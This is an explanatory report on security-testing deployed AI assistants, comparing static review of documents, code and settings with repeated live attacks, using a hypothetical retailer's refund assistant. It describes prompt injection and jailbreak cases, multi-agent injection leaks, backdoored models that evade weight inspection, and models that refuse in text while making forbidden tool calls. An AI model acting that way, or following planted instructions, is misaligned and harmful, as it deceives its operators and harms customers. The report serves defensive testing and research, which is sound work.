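# Testing Deployed AI Systems for Security: Repeated Penetration Testing and Static Review

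## Static review, live testing and the terms used for each

Security testing an AI system means trying to find out whether someone could make it act against the people who run it or rely on it. The test covers the whole deployed system, which includes the language model and the instructions, filters, data sources, tools and permissions that surround it when people use it. People judge the security of such a system in two main ways. They read its documents, code and settings and the vendor's account of what the model refuses to do, or they attack the system and record what happens.

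Some security writers now argue that reviewing documents is not enough. Singh (2026) makes this argument to members of ISACA, an association of IT auditors, in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, using an imagined case. A company assistant passes its security review: the vendor's certificates are in order and some trial prompts turn up nothing. Weeks later, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its full operating instructions just by chatting with it. In the subtitle, Singh proposes moving from policy review to "behavioral stress testing". Whether that remedy follows, and what it would involve, depends on several distinctions that are easier to draw with an example.

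### A retailer's assistant

A hypothetical online retailer has a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model rented from an outside supplier. The assistant answers questions in a chat window, reads customers' emails to the help desk, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Before every conversation, the model receives a page of instructions from the retailer, called the system prompt. These include refunding only goods returned within thirty days and discussing an order only with the customer who placed it. Ordinary code, which the model cannot alter, rejects any single refund above £200.

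The retailer's main security objectives are to prevent refunds that its policy does not allow and to keep each customer's details from other customers. Someone who gets a refund for a coat he kept has defeated the system, even if he never broke into a server.

### Reading a system and running it

Static review means judging a system from its documents, code, settings, model files or stated policies, without running attacks on it. Behaviour-based verification means judging it by what it does when someone tries to make it fail. A static reviewer at the retailer would confirm the £200 limit in the refund code, check which customer records the assistant's account can reach, and read the system prompt. A tester would try, through the chat window, to get a refund for a parcel they had not returned.

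Security guidance distinguished static review from live testing long before chatbots. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US standards agency NIST, separates "examination" from "testing". Examination covers inspecting, reviewing and analysing the object being assessed. Testing means exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. Interviewing staff is a third method. The guide advises organisations to combine techniques because none gives a full picture alone.

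The terms "static" and "dynamic" come from the study of programs. Ernst, in *Static and dynamic analysis*, describes static analysis as examining code and reasoning about every way it might behave when run. If the analysis is sound, its conclusions hold for all inputs, but they can be imprecise. For example, a static analysis of a function that returns the absolute value of a number may establish only that the result is never negative. Dynamic analysis involves running the program and observing its behaviour. Its results are exact for the runs observed but aren't guaranteed to hold for others.

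Static review of an AI system uses Ernst's term "static" without offering the same guarantee. A compiler can prove something about code by analysing it statically, but reading a policy against disclosing customer data proves nothing about whether the system discloses it. Static review also covers quite different activities, some of them technical. Peterson, who works in product marketing at the AI security company TrojAI, describes model file scanning as a search for known threats in what a model contains, and contrasts it with adversarial testing of what the model does. She recommends using both.

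A fixed benchmark is a set list of prompts that someone runs against a model, scoring the replies. It falls between static review and live testing. Unlike static review, it observes the model's behaviour, but its prompts stay the same whatever the model replies, while a real attacker who fails will try something else. An attack that changes in response to the target is called an adaptive attack, and a fixed benchmark contains none. Ernst's caution about test suites also applies to benchmarks. Unless the inputs are well chosen, the results may describe the suite and not the program, and it can be hard to tell which.

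In *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, NVISO, a security firm that sells penetration testing, describes a case of this kind. An unnamed team launched a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its system prompt, after testing it against a suite that included known jailbreak patterns. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation that was not in the suite. The anecdote shows how a system can pass a test suite and still fail, but not how often this happens.

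### Dijkstra's remark and his remedy

The best-known statement of what tests cannot do comes from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concludes that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

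(Ernst adds the theoretical exception: a suite that contained every possible input and every interaction with the environment would settle the matter. For programs of any size nobody can build one.)

Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and reason from its structure, rather than to test harder. In *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, he wrote that a proof of correctness should depend only upon the program text. This is a strong argument for static reasoning, so anyone who quotes his remark to support attacking AI systems has to explain why his remedy is not available for them. People usually answer by pointing to what a language model is.

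### How a language model differs from ordinary software

In ordinary software, the rules are written in code. The retailer's refund limit is one line, and a competent reader can tell which amounts it will block. The model learns its rules through training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model produces suitable text, and no single line sets out when a plea for a refund will succeed. NVISO says the logic is no longer fully visible in the source code. A supplier has the numbers, but nobody can yet use them for the kind of reasoning Dijkstra had in mind, which here would mean working out what the assistant will do with a new email. Authentication, rate limits and input checks in the code around the model remain deterministic, and NVISO accepts that conventional tests still suit them.

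A model's output is also sampled. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers even if nothing in the system has changed. A refusal, or a reply that turns down the request, is the result of one such series of draws. Operators can remove much of the variation by fixing the random seed or always taking the most probable token. This makes a test easier to repeat, but NVISO points out that somebody can still manipulate the model into breaking policy. Even with these settings, a slightly reworded request is a different input and can get a different answer.

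In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026) argue that variable output changes the form of the evidence from a security test. Testers run the scenario repeatedly, estimate how often it succeeds and record the conditions. Even a moderate probability of failure may matter, they argue, where the consequence is severe. The trade publication SC Media takes a less useful view, that variable output makes it impossible to develop reproducible exploits by standard methods. This claim is too strong if an exploit that works in about a third of tries can count as reproducible.

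In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C uses an older attack to explain how a language model receives its input. Databases take commands in a language named SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a web form, and the database executes it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the user's text in a way that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection. It receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it.

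David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever come, and he would put more weight on ordinary code that limits what the system can do. The £200 cap is one such limit. Allahbakhsh and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They point to research that tries to restore a ranking between trusted and untrusted text, and conclude that the separation is fragile and hard to validate, but do not call it impossible. On either view, the retailer cannot assume that the model will treat a customer's email only as something to read.

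### Jailbreaks, injections, penetration tests and red teams

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a homework helper has safeguards against giving finished answers. A pupil jailbreaks it by asking for a play scene in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the helper writes the scene with the answers in it.

A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides what the operator told the system to do. A user may type it, or it may be hidden in material the system reads, which makes the injection indirect. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line of text in his CV telling the tool to approve him for interview, and the tool approves him. At the retailer, the hidden instruction could arrive in an email about a late parcel. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap when a user types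 text that defeats the operator's instructions, and people use the terms loosely. NVISO's glossary, for example, counts attempts to bypass instructions as jailbreaks. The difference is clearest in indirect injection, where the user may be innocent and the attacker may never interact with the system directly.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, with a defined scope, to find out whether an attacker can violate its stated security objectives. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects seven definitions. In several of them, assessors working under specific constraints try to defeat a system's security features. One gives the assessors all available documentation, including source code, so penetration testers may also read this material and then try the attacks it suggests. For the retailer, two hired specialists might try to obtain a refund for goods that were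 never returned, using a copy of the shop stocked with dummy orders.

Success in a penetration test used to mean reaching a file, gaining a privilege or taking over a machine. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts a system as penetrated when an attacker with explicitly stated capabilities can feasibly cause model-driven behaviour that violates an operational objective. In their example, an assistant sorts security alerts for a company's analysts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident. The assistant has failed at its one job, even though no password leaked and no server was compromised. Their definition does not count every mistake as a penetration. If the retailer's assistant misreads a date and refunds an honest customer a day late, that is only an error, but it would be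 a penetration if a customer could cause the refund by what he writes.

Red teaming is a broad term for adversarial testing that covers harmful output as well as security breaches. A penetration test is one form of it. A red team at the retailer might also try to make the assistant insult a customer, which costs no money and exposes no data. Practitioners disagree about what the term covers. In HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, a specialist who goes by Rez0 uses it only for attacks on real applications with AI features, not for tests of whether a standalone model follows ethical rules.

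### Two meanings of "repeated"

Repeated testing can mean many attempts within one test or new tests over time. An attempt is one try of one attack against one objective. A campaign is a series of attempts, each of which may build on earlier results. A retest is a new test of the same deployed system at a later date or after a change.

Testers make many attempts because of randomness, since an attack that fails now may work on a later try. Suppose the retailer's testers break its two aims into ten narrower objectives and make twenty attempts at each, two hundred in all. A judge, which may be a person, another model, or a rule such as "did money leave the account?", decides which attempts succeeded. Six attempts succeed, all on two of the objectives. The attack success rate is then 3% of attempts or 20% of objectives, so the retailer needs the denominator to interpret the figure. The 20% is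 also the success within *k* attempts, the share of objectives achieved at least once in *k* tries, where *k* is twenty. If all two hundred attempts had failed, the testers would have a clean result. Its value would depend partly on coverage, the share of the relevant objectives, entry points, languages and attack types that they had tried.

Systems are retested because the supplier may replace the model, the retailer may edit its instructions, and attackers may learn new methods. Retesting is an old idea in security. LIMSWiki's *Penetration test* notes that the payment card industry's data standard requires penetration tests on a regular schedule and after system changes.

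Making many attempts in one round of testing does not replace repeating the test over time, and the reverse is also true. Two hundred attempts in March provide no evidence about a model that the supplier installed in May. If a tester makes only one attempt each month, and the system refuses a refund in March but grants one in April, the tester cannot tell whether the system got worse or the result differed by chance.

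### The argument in premises

The case for attacking deployed systems repeatedly runs as follows.

1. A refusal is one sampled reply to one wording of a request.
2. A model's behaviour depends on its context: the conversation so far, the material it has read, and the instructions and tools around it.
3. A model's rules are learned, so its documents, code and settings do not determine how it will behave under attack.
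4. The system changes after its release, and so do the attacks on it.
5. Therefore, only repeated attacks on the running system give current evidence of how well it resists attack.

The premises support different parts of the conclusion. Testers need to make many attempts at each objective because the model's outputs are sampled. They need to attack the assistant with its inbox and refund tool connected, rather than the bare model, because its behavior depends on context. They need to retest because the system changes. The word "only" in the conclusion depends on the claim about learned rules. If a reviewer could work out from the paperwork how the assistant would treat a hostile email, nobody would need to send one.

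## What a review of documents, code and settings can settle

A review settles the most when the text under review directly controls what the system does. The retailer's refund code enforces the £200 limit, but the thirty-day rule is written in the system prompt and takes effect only if the model follows it. Other things a reviewer can read, such as policy documents, model files and the list of connected tools, also vary in how directly they control the system.

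### Policy documents, model cards and system prompts

A reviewer usually starts with the retailer's policies and the model card, in which a supplier describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Some laws require such documents, and reading them turns up defects. The card may describe an older model than the one the retailer now rents. It may report tests of the model alone, although the retailer has connected it to an inbox and a refund tool. The policies may not authorize anyone to switch the assistant off.

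None of this shows what the assistant will do with a hostile email, and a card's list of things the model refuses is weak evidence too. In *After the Party*, a study of a public registry of add-ons for AI agents, Xiong and Zhang (2026) argue more generally that a producer's documentation certifies something narrow and does not certify safety or observed behaviour.

The system prompt is more useful to a reviewer. It may contain a staff discount code, which an attacker could coax out of the assistant. It may contradict itself, with one line limiting refunds to thirty days and another telling the assistant to do whatever keeps a customer happy. The reviewer can also look for the code that enforces each rule in the prompt. At the retailer, this check shows that the thirty-day rule exists only in the prompt, so if a customer talks the model out of it, nothing else prevents a late refund. The reviewer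 cannot tell from the prompt how often customers would succeed.

### Permissions and the code around the model

The case for static review is strongest for permissions and for limits enforced in code. If the assistant's account cannot change a customer's password, no email can make the assistant change one. If testers try a thousand times to get a £500 refund and fail every time, they have learned only about those thousand attempts. A reviewer who reads the line that checks the amount against the £200 limit, and confirms that every refund passes through it, has ruled out a £500 refund for every possible email. Dijkstra wanted this kind of reasoning, and it is possible here because the limit is ordinary code.

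The argument depends on the limit being enforced outside the model and on there being no way around it. If the retailer later adds an uncapped tool for issuing goodwill credits, the model could use it to give away more than £200. The reviewer also has to read exactly what the check covers. The retailer's code rejects any *single* refund above £200 but doesn't cap the total, so it would allow fifty refunds of £199, which come to £9,950. A careful reader could spot this in a minute, but testers asked to get one refund above £200 might never notice it.

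Reading the code also helps with the retailer's other objective, keeping each customer's details private from other customers. If the order lookup accepts any order number the model supplies, only the system prompt prevents one customer from getting another's address. The model cannot fetch other people's orders if the code takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that customer's orders.

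In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give this argument a mathematical form. They designed a small programming language for agents, systems in which a model plans a task and calls tools to carry it out. Every piece of data carries a label recording whether it is secret or untrusted, and tools check the labels before they act. They proved that even a fully compromised model has no authority beyond its library of tools, as long as its plan does not use a command that marks untrusted data as trusted. The proof assumes that developers labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive operation, which someone still has to confirm by reading the library.

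A review of documents, code and settings can't show how the model will use the permissions it has. For example, the model could refund £150 for a coat the customer never returned without exceeding any limit in the retailer's code.

### Separating instructions from data by design

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further than a cap by limiting which actions an email can cause. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program specifying which tools to call. A separate, quarantined model processes untrusted material such as emails. It can return values to the program but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security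 policies before each tool call.

Suppose an employee of the retailer asks such a system to summarise a customer's email and send the summary to the warehouse. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result. The email contains a hidden instruction to refund £150. This instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text for the summary, and nothing in the email can add a refund step to the program.

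This guarantee is a form of control-flow integrity, meaning that the tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs and affect the values that pass through the plan, so the hidden text could make the summary false. CaMeL's security policies deal with some of these cases. For example, a policy can stop the program from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

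The separation reduces the number of tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, with its security policies turned off, using five models on a benchmark of multi-step workplace tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Turning the policies on can lower it much further. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of sixteen banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 of 48 with them. The policies were so strict that they made many of the tasks impossible.

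Their own agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 with its checks always on, though the margins of error are wide because there were only sixteen tasks. This was possible partly because its plan can declare certain data trusted before the agent reads anything untrusted. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had rewritten the file. Tracking where data came from can block such a payment only by blocking every payment made on a file's instructions, including legitimate ones.

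Performance falls further for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had this model write long programs with branches for whatever might appear. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They also showed how an attacker could exploit the branches. Many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice, so they disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked it while following its plan and was taken to the attacker's site.

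#### When secure parts make an insecure system

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages. This agent treated requests from the coordinator as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and sent the email.

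The researchers then proved that, under mild assumptions, the same weakness exists in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data. A reviewer who approved the three agents one at a time would have missed it. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. This lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. *CaMeLoT* (2026), another successor, extends static checking with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

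Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested the designs against 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of these tests with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. But attacks on GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 0.0% of tests with no protection, and the researchers warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. The test results alone don't distinguish these two zeros, but multi-CaMeL's design also explains why the attacks fail, and that explanation should hold for attacks outside the benchmark.

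That argument holds only if the code implements it correctly. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on, and it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But they also read its interpreter and found ways for secrets to leak. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a secret value causes the program to change it, but not if a secret value causes the program to leave it unchanged, which reveals just as much. A program could use this flaw, which the benchmark attacks had not exposed, to reveal to an outsider whether a bank balance is above some threshold.

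A reviewer should also be wary of products that use only part of the design. *INFUSE* (2026) added a "CaMeL-style" gate to agents that run shell commands, without the interpreter or the quarantined model, and found that attacks succeeded about as often as before. Progent, a gate that restricts tools to only the privileges a task needs, reduced task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations.

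### Model files

The retailer rents its model and has no model file to inspect. A company that downloads a model faces another risk, because some file formats can carry programs that run as soon as someone loads the model. The best-known is pickle, from the Python programming language. Scanners search such files for suspicious commands, usually by checking them against a list of forbidden ones. Other formats, such as SafeTensors, prevent this kind of attack because they hold only weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

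Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, compared five static tools on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 benign ones. They also tested their own tool, ModelShield, which loads and runs the model and monitors what it does to the computer.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Static, list of permitted commands | 0 | 51 |
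| ModelAudit | Static | 2 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Static | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static | 9 | 16 |
| Fickling | Static | 82 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the file | 37 | 0 |

Fickling did so badly because it could not parse the files' packaging. The 16 false alarms from ModelScan and from PickleScan came from a command that harmless models use routinely. An attacker can also hide a forbidden command by compressing the file. Ali and Case tried four static scanners on five such files, and none of the scanners detected any of them.

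False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where malicious files are rare. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from public platforms. Together, the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. Someone relying on the scanners would have had to examine about seventy flagged files to find each malicious one.

Running the files also missed some cases. ModelShield detected five of those eight. Of its 37 misses in the table, 23 were files that ran but did nothing harmful, and most of these only printed a message. Others needed Windows, or software that the test machine lacked. Ali and Case conclude that static analysis is still needed to detect malicious code that does not run during a test.

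A reviewer also needs to know whether a scanner could read the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that researchers uploaded malicious models in the Skops format to Hugging Face, the largest public platform for models. None of the platform's scanners supported the format, but the platform labelled the files "Safe".

Even a perfect scan would show only whether loading the file runs hostile code. A file that passes can still contain a model that gives refunds to anyone who asks.

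### Connected tools

A reviewer can list the tools an assistant may call and check who publishes each one, what it does and whether the assistant needs it. An unnecessary tool is a defect, which the reviewer can fix by removing the tool. The remaining tools are harder to judge because a model reads their descriptions as text, and a hostile publisher can put instructions in them.

Many assistants connect to outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, and one scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that reads only the list of tools a server advertises. It flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish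 between them on that set. It missed instructions that the attacker had reworded, and it could not detect changes to a tool's code when the tool's description stayed the same.

Agents can also load skills, which are files of written instructions for a task. Results for skill scanners vary widely. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a Cisco scanner with different settings caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of benign ones, in a test on skills from sources kept out of the training data. A buyer can learn very little from a detection rate without knowing the false-alarm rate, the settings and the set of skills tested.

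Xiong and Zhang looked at the scanners that a working registry uses. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and shows the results of three scanners. They disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged. Two security specialists then labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the scanners' results, marking any skill that deserved a human look. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that people would flag, and the worst 22%. People would also have flagged about 24% of those that every scanner had passed. (A flag here is broader than a finding of malice, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of the passed skills were attacks.)

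Xiong and Zhang add that the same skill can have different powers on different systems, because the host's settings decide which tools it can reach. The retailer's time is therefore better spent reviewing the permission settings than the skill's text, since the £200 limit still applies even if the skill's text calls for a £5,000 refund.

### Reading behaviour from the weights

Nobody can yet predict from a model's weights how it will answer a new email, but researchers have had some success with the narrower problem of finding backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input.

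Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the original model that was fine-tuned to make the suspect. It subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement for a few clean models. The token that stands out most is the candidate. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

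This is evidence against the claim that nobody can read learned behaviour from weights, but it is fragile. When Khilar trained eight more models with a penalty for showing the telltale pattern, the method failed on all eight, while the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters, and cites other work on a related method that only classifies models as poisoned or clean. That method's score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Those proofs may not apply to backdoors installed through ordinary training.

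*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that hidden conditional behaviour has survived safety training in experiments. Running the model does not always expose such behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 outputs, without any prompt, from a model with a planted behaviour, and only one was related to it. But a more systematic Microsoft scanner, which also runs the model, detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

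Even if nobody planted a backdoor in the retailer's model, a customer's email might exploit some other weakness to get an improper refund. Khilar's comparison would not find that weakness, because the clean models would probably have it too.

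## Why a model's refusal is weak evidence of security

A tester who asks the retailer's assistant for an improper refund and gets a refusal has learned more than a reviewer who reads the model card, because the tester has seen the system respond. But that refusal is weak evidence that the system is secure. The assistant might grant the same request an hour later, or if the tester worded it differently. It might also refuse in the chat window and issue the refund anyway. If the tester uses software to count refusals, the software may count responses that aren't refusals.

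### The same request can get a different reply

Each reply is a random draw, so a refusal may be only the most common of several possible replies. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

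At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the labels still changed for about 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in how graphics chips round numbers and to inconsistency in the judge. The changes were most common where the rule is unclear. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests that seemed to concern copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

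Twenty tries will usually miss a reply that a model gives once in a thousand. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 randomly drawn replies was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

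(Ten thousand tries also give the judge 10,000 chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63% of requests through its own errors. Olmo's low figure suggests that this judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies.)

Whether a model refuses also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models on an old persuasion technique: asking for too much, accepting the refusal and then asking for less. The smaller request was for an opinion, such as which institution of some type most deserved a particular criticism. The larger one was for a ranking of all of them and an insult for anyone who disagreed with the ranking. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when Jordan asked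 it directly and 65.8% of the time after it had refused the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

These requests were hardly attacks, and the technique did not significantly increase any model's compliance when Jordan tried it on refused requests from public benchmarks. But the final request was worded identically in both conditions, so a refusal in a fresh conversation did not predict the reply later in a longer one. Jordan also found that all nine models complied less often if they had just answered a harmless factual question. A tester who starts with harmless questions might therefore see more refusals than an attacker who makes the request immediately.

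### Wording, language and claimed purpose

An attacker need not use the tester's wording. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The effect varies with what the user requests. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, made small changes to prompts that the models had refused. For some kinds of text, notably ransomware notes, more than 20% of the refusals changed. For executable malware, none of the changes got past either model's refusal. Testing only the malware prompts would therefore have overstated how reliably the models refuse to write ransomware notes.

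Rewording can also change what the user is asking for. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. These answers don't necessarily show that the safeguards failed, because explaining how refund fraud works is different from giving instructions for committing it, and the models may have been right to explain it. A tester should count a reworded request as a successful attack only if the answer provides the material originally requested.

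A model that refuses a request in English may also comply with it in another language. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a study of models that use tools, tested only English prompts and warns that jailbreaks in other languages may produce different patterns. If the retailer's customers write in Polish, its testers need to try prompts in Polish.

People also tell models why they want something, and the model usually cannot check whether the reason is true. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models act as attackers, so a refusal would mean declining to break into a computer. Each model made 100 separate runs against a server with three deliberately vulnerable services: a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. The opening instructions described the job as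 an authorised security assessment. A control program carried out the model's commands and sent back the results.

None of the 400 runs contained a lasting refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen2.5-Coder in 25. The other runs didn't get into all three for reasons such as stopping too early, running out of turns or losing the connection to the model. Relying on these models to refuse this kind of work would have given no protection from someone who claimed to have permission.

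If a model refused in either of its first two turns, the control program sent another message stressing that the work was authorised. It also prodded models that repeated themselves or got stuck. Erdem therefore claims only that no model kept refusing in this set-up. The study used one target and one wording of the instructions, and none of the models was the strongest available when Erdem ran the tests in March 2026. Erdem did no runs without the claim of authorisation, so the study cannot show how much that claim contributed, or whether the models would have attacked the server without it.

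### Refusing in words while acting through tools

An assistant with a refund tool can call it and then tell the customer that the refund is against policy, so the reply is only part of what the assistant does.

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for this pattern in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They built mock workplaces in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each workplace had four or five tools, invented personal data and rules about which tool calls were forbidden. For each field they wrote seven attack scenarios. Two asked the model to play a persona, three adapted requests from an existing benchmark, and two made the forbidden request directly. They ran every scenario with three versions of the system prompt. One was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one urged it to use its tools freely.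 The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including runs of harmless control scenarios.

Each run received separate scores for the model's text and its actions. A run was safe in text if the model's final message contained a refusal and none of the planted personal data. It was safe in action if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. The table gives the percentage of attack runs that were safe in text but not in action.

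| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt to check authorisation | Prompt to use tools freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

A model that seldom refuses has few chances to contradict itself, which can make these figures look small. The share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call is a better measure of what a refusal is worth. When the prompt urged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. With the prompt to check authorisation, the rates fell to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek, but the six models still produced 219 contradictory runs, almost half of them in the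 legal scenarios.

Some of these cases may be less serious than they appear. The tool calls came before the final message, so a model might have looked up a patient's record, determined that it should not share it, and refused. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a violation because the model made the forbidden query. The harm depends on the tool. Reading a record without disclosing it may do little harm, but a refund has already gone through by the time the assistant writes its refusal.

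The scoring was also somewhat strict, flagging a forbidden call in 3.8% of the harmless control runs and in 14.2% of DeepSeek's. The tools were mock-ups that returned data to any caller, whereas a real system might have blocked some of the calls.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models refused in ordinary chat and what they did when given tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but with tools its behaviour diverged from the refusal on 52% of the requests it had refused. Command-R-7B refused at a similar rate in chat but diverged only about a fifth as often, a difference that comparing their chat refusals would not have revealed. Adding safety instructions to the prompt cut the divergence rate for Google's Gemma from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39%.

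Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that safety training is responsible, because it mostly rewards models for refusing in text and may have less effect on how they choose tool calls. This remains a hypothesis, since they observed only the models' behaviour. They also tried a program that blocked forbidden calls from outside the model. It did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted such calls, but under the neutral prompt it cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The retailer's £200 limit works the same way, whatever the assistant says to the customer.

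### Counting refusals that never happened

An early draft of Erdem's study reported that Claude refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem later checked the logs and found that Claude had never refused. Anthropic's service was short of capacity that night, and 91 of the 1,135 calls to it returned an overload error. The control program recorded these errors as refusals. It responded to an error in the first two turns by stressing that the work was authorised, and ended the run if an error came later. Forty-two of Claude's 100 runs contained at least one such error, and the study counted 39 of those runs as cut short.

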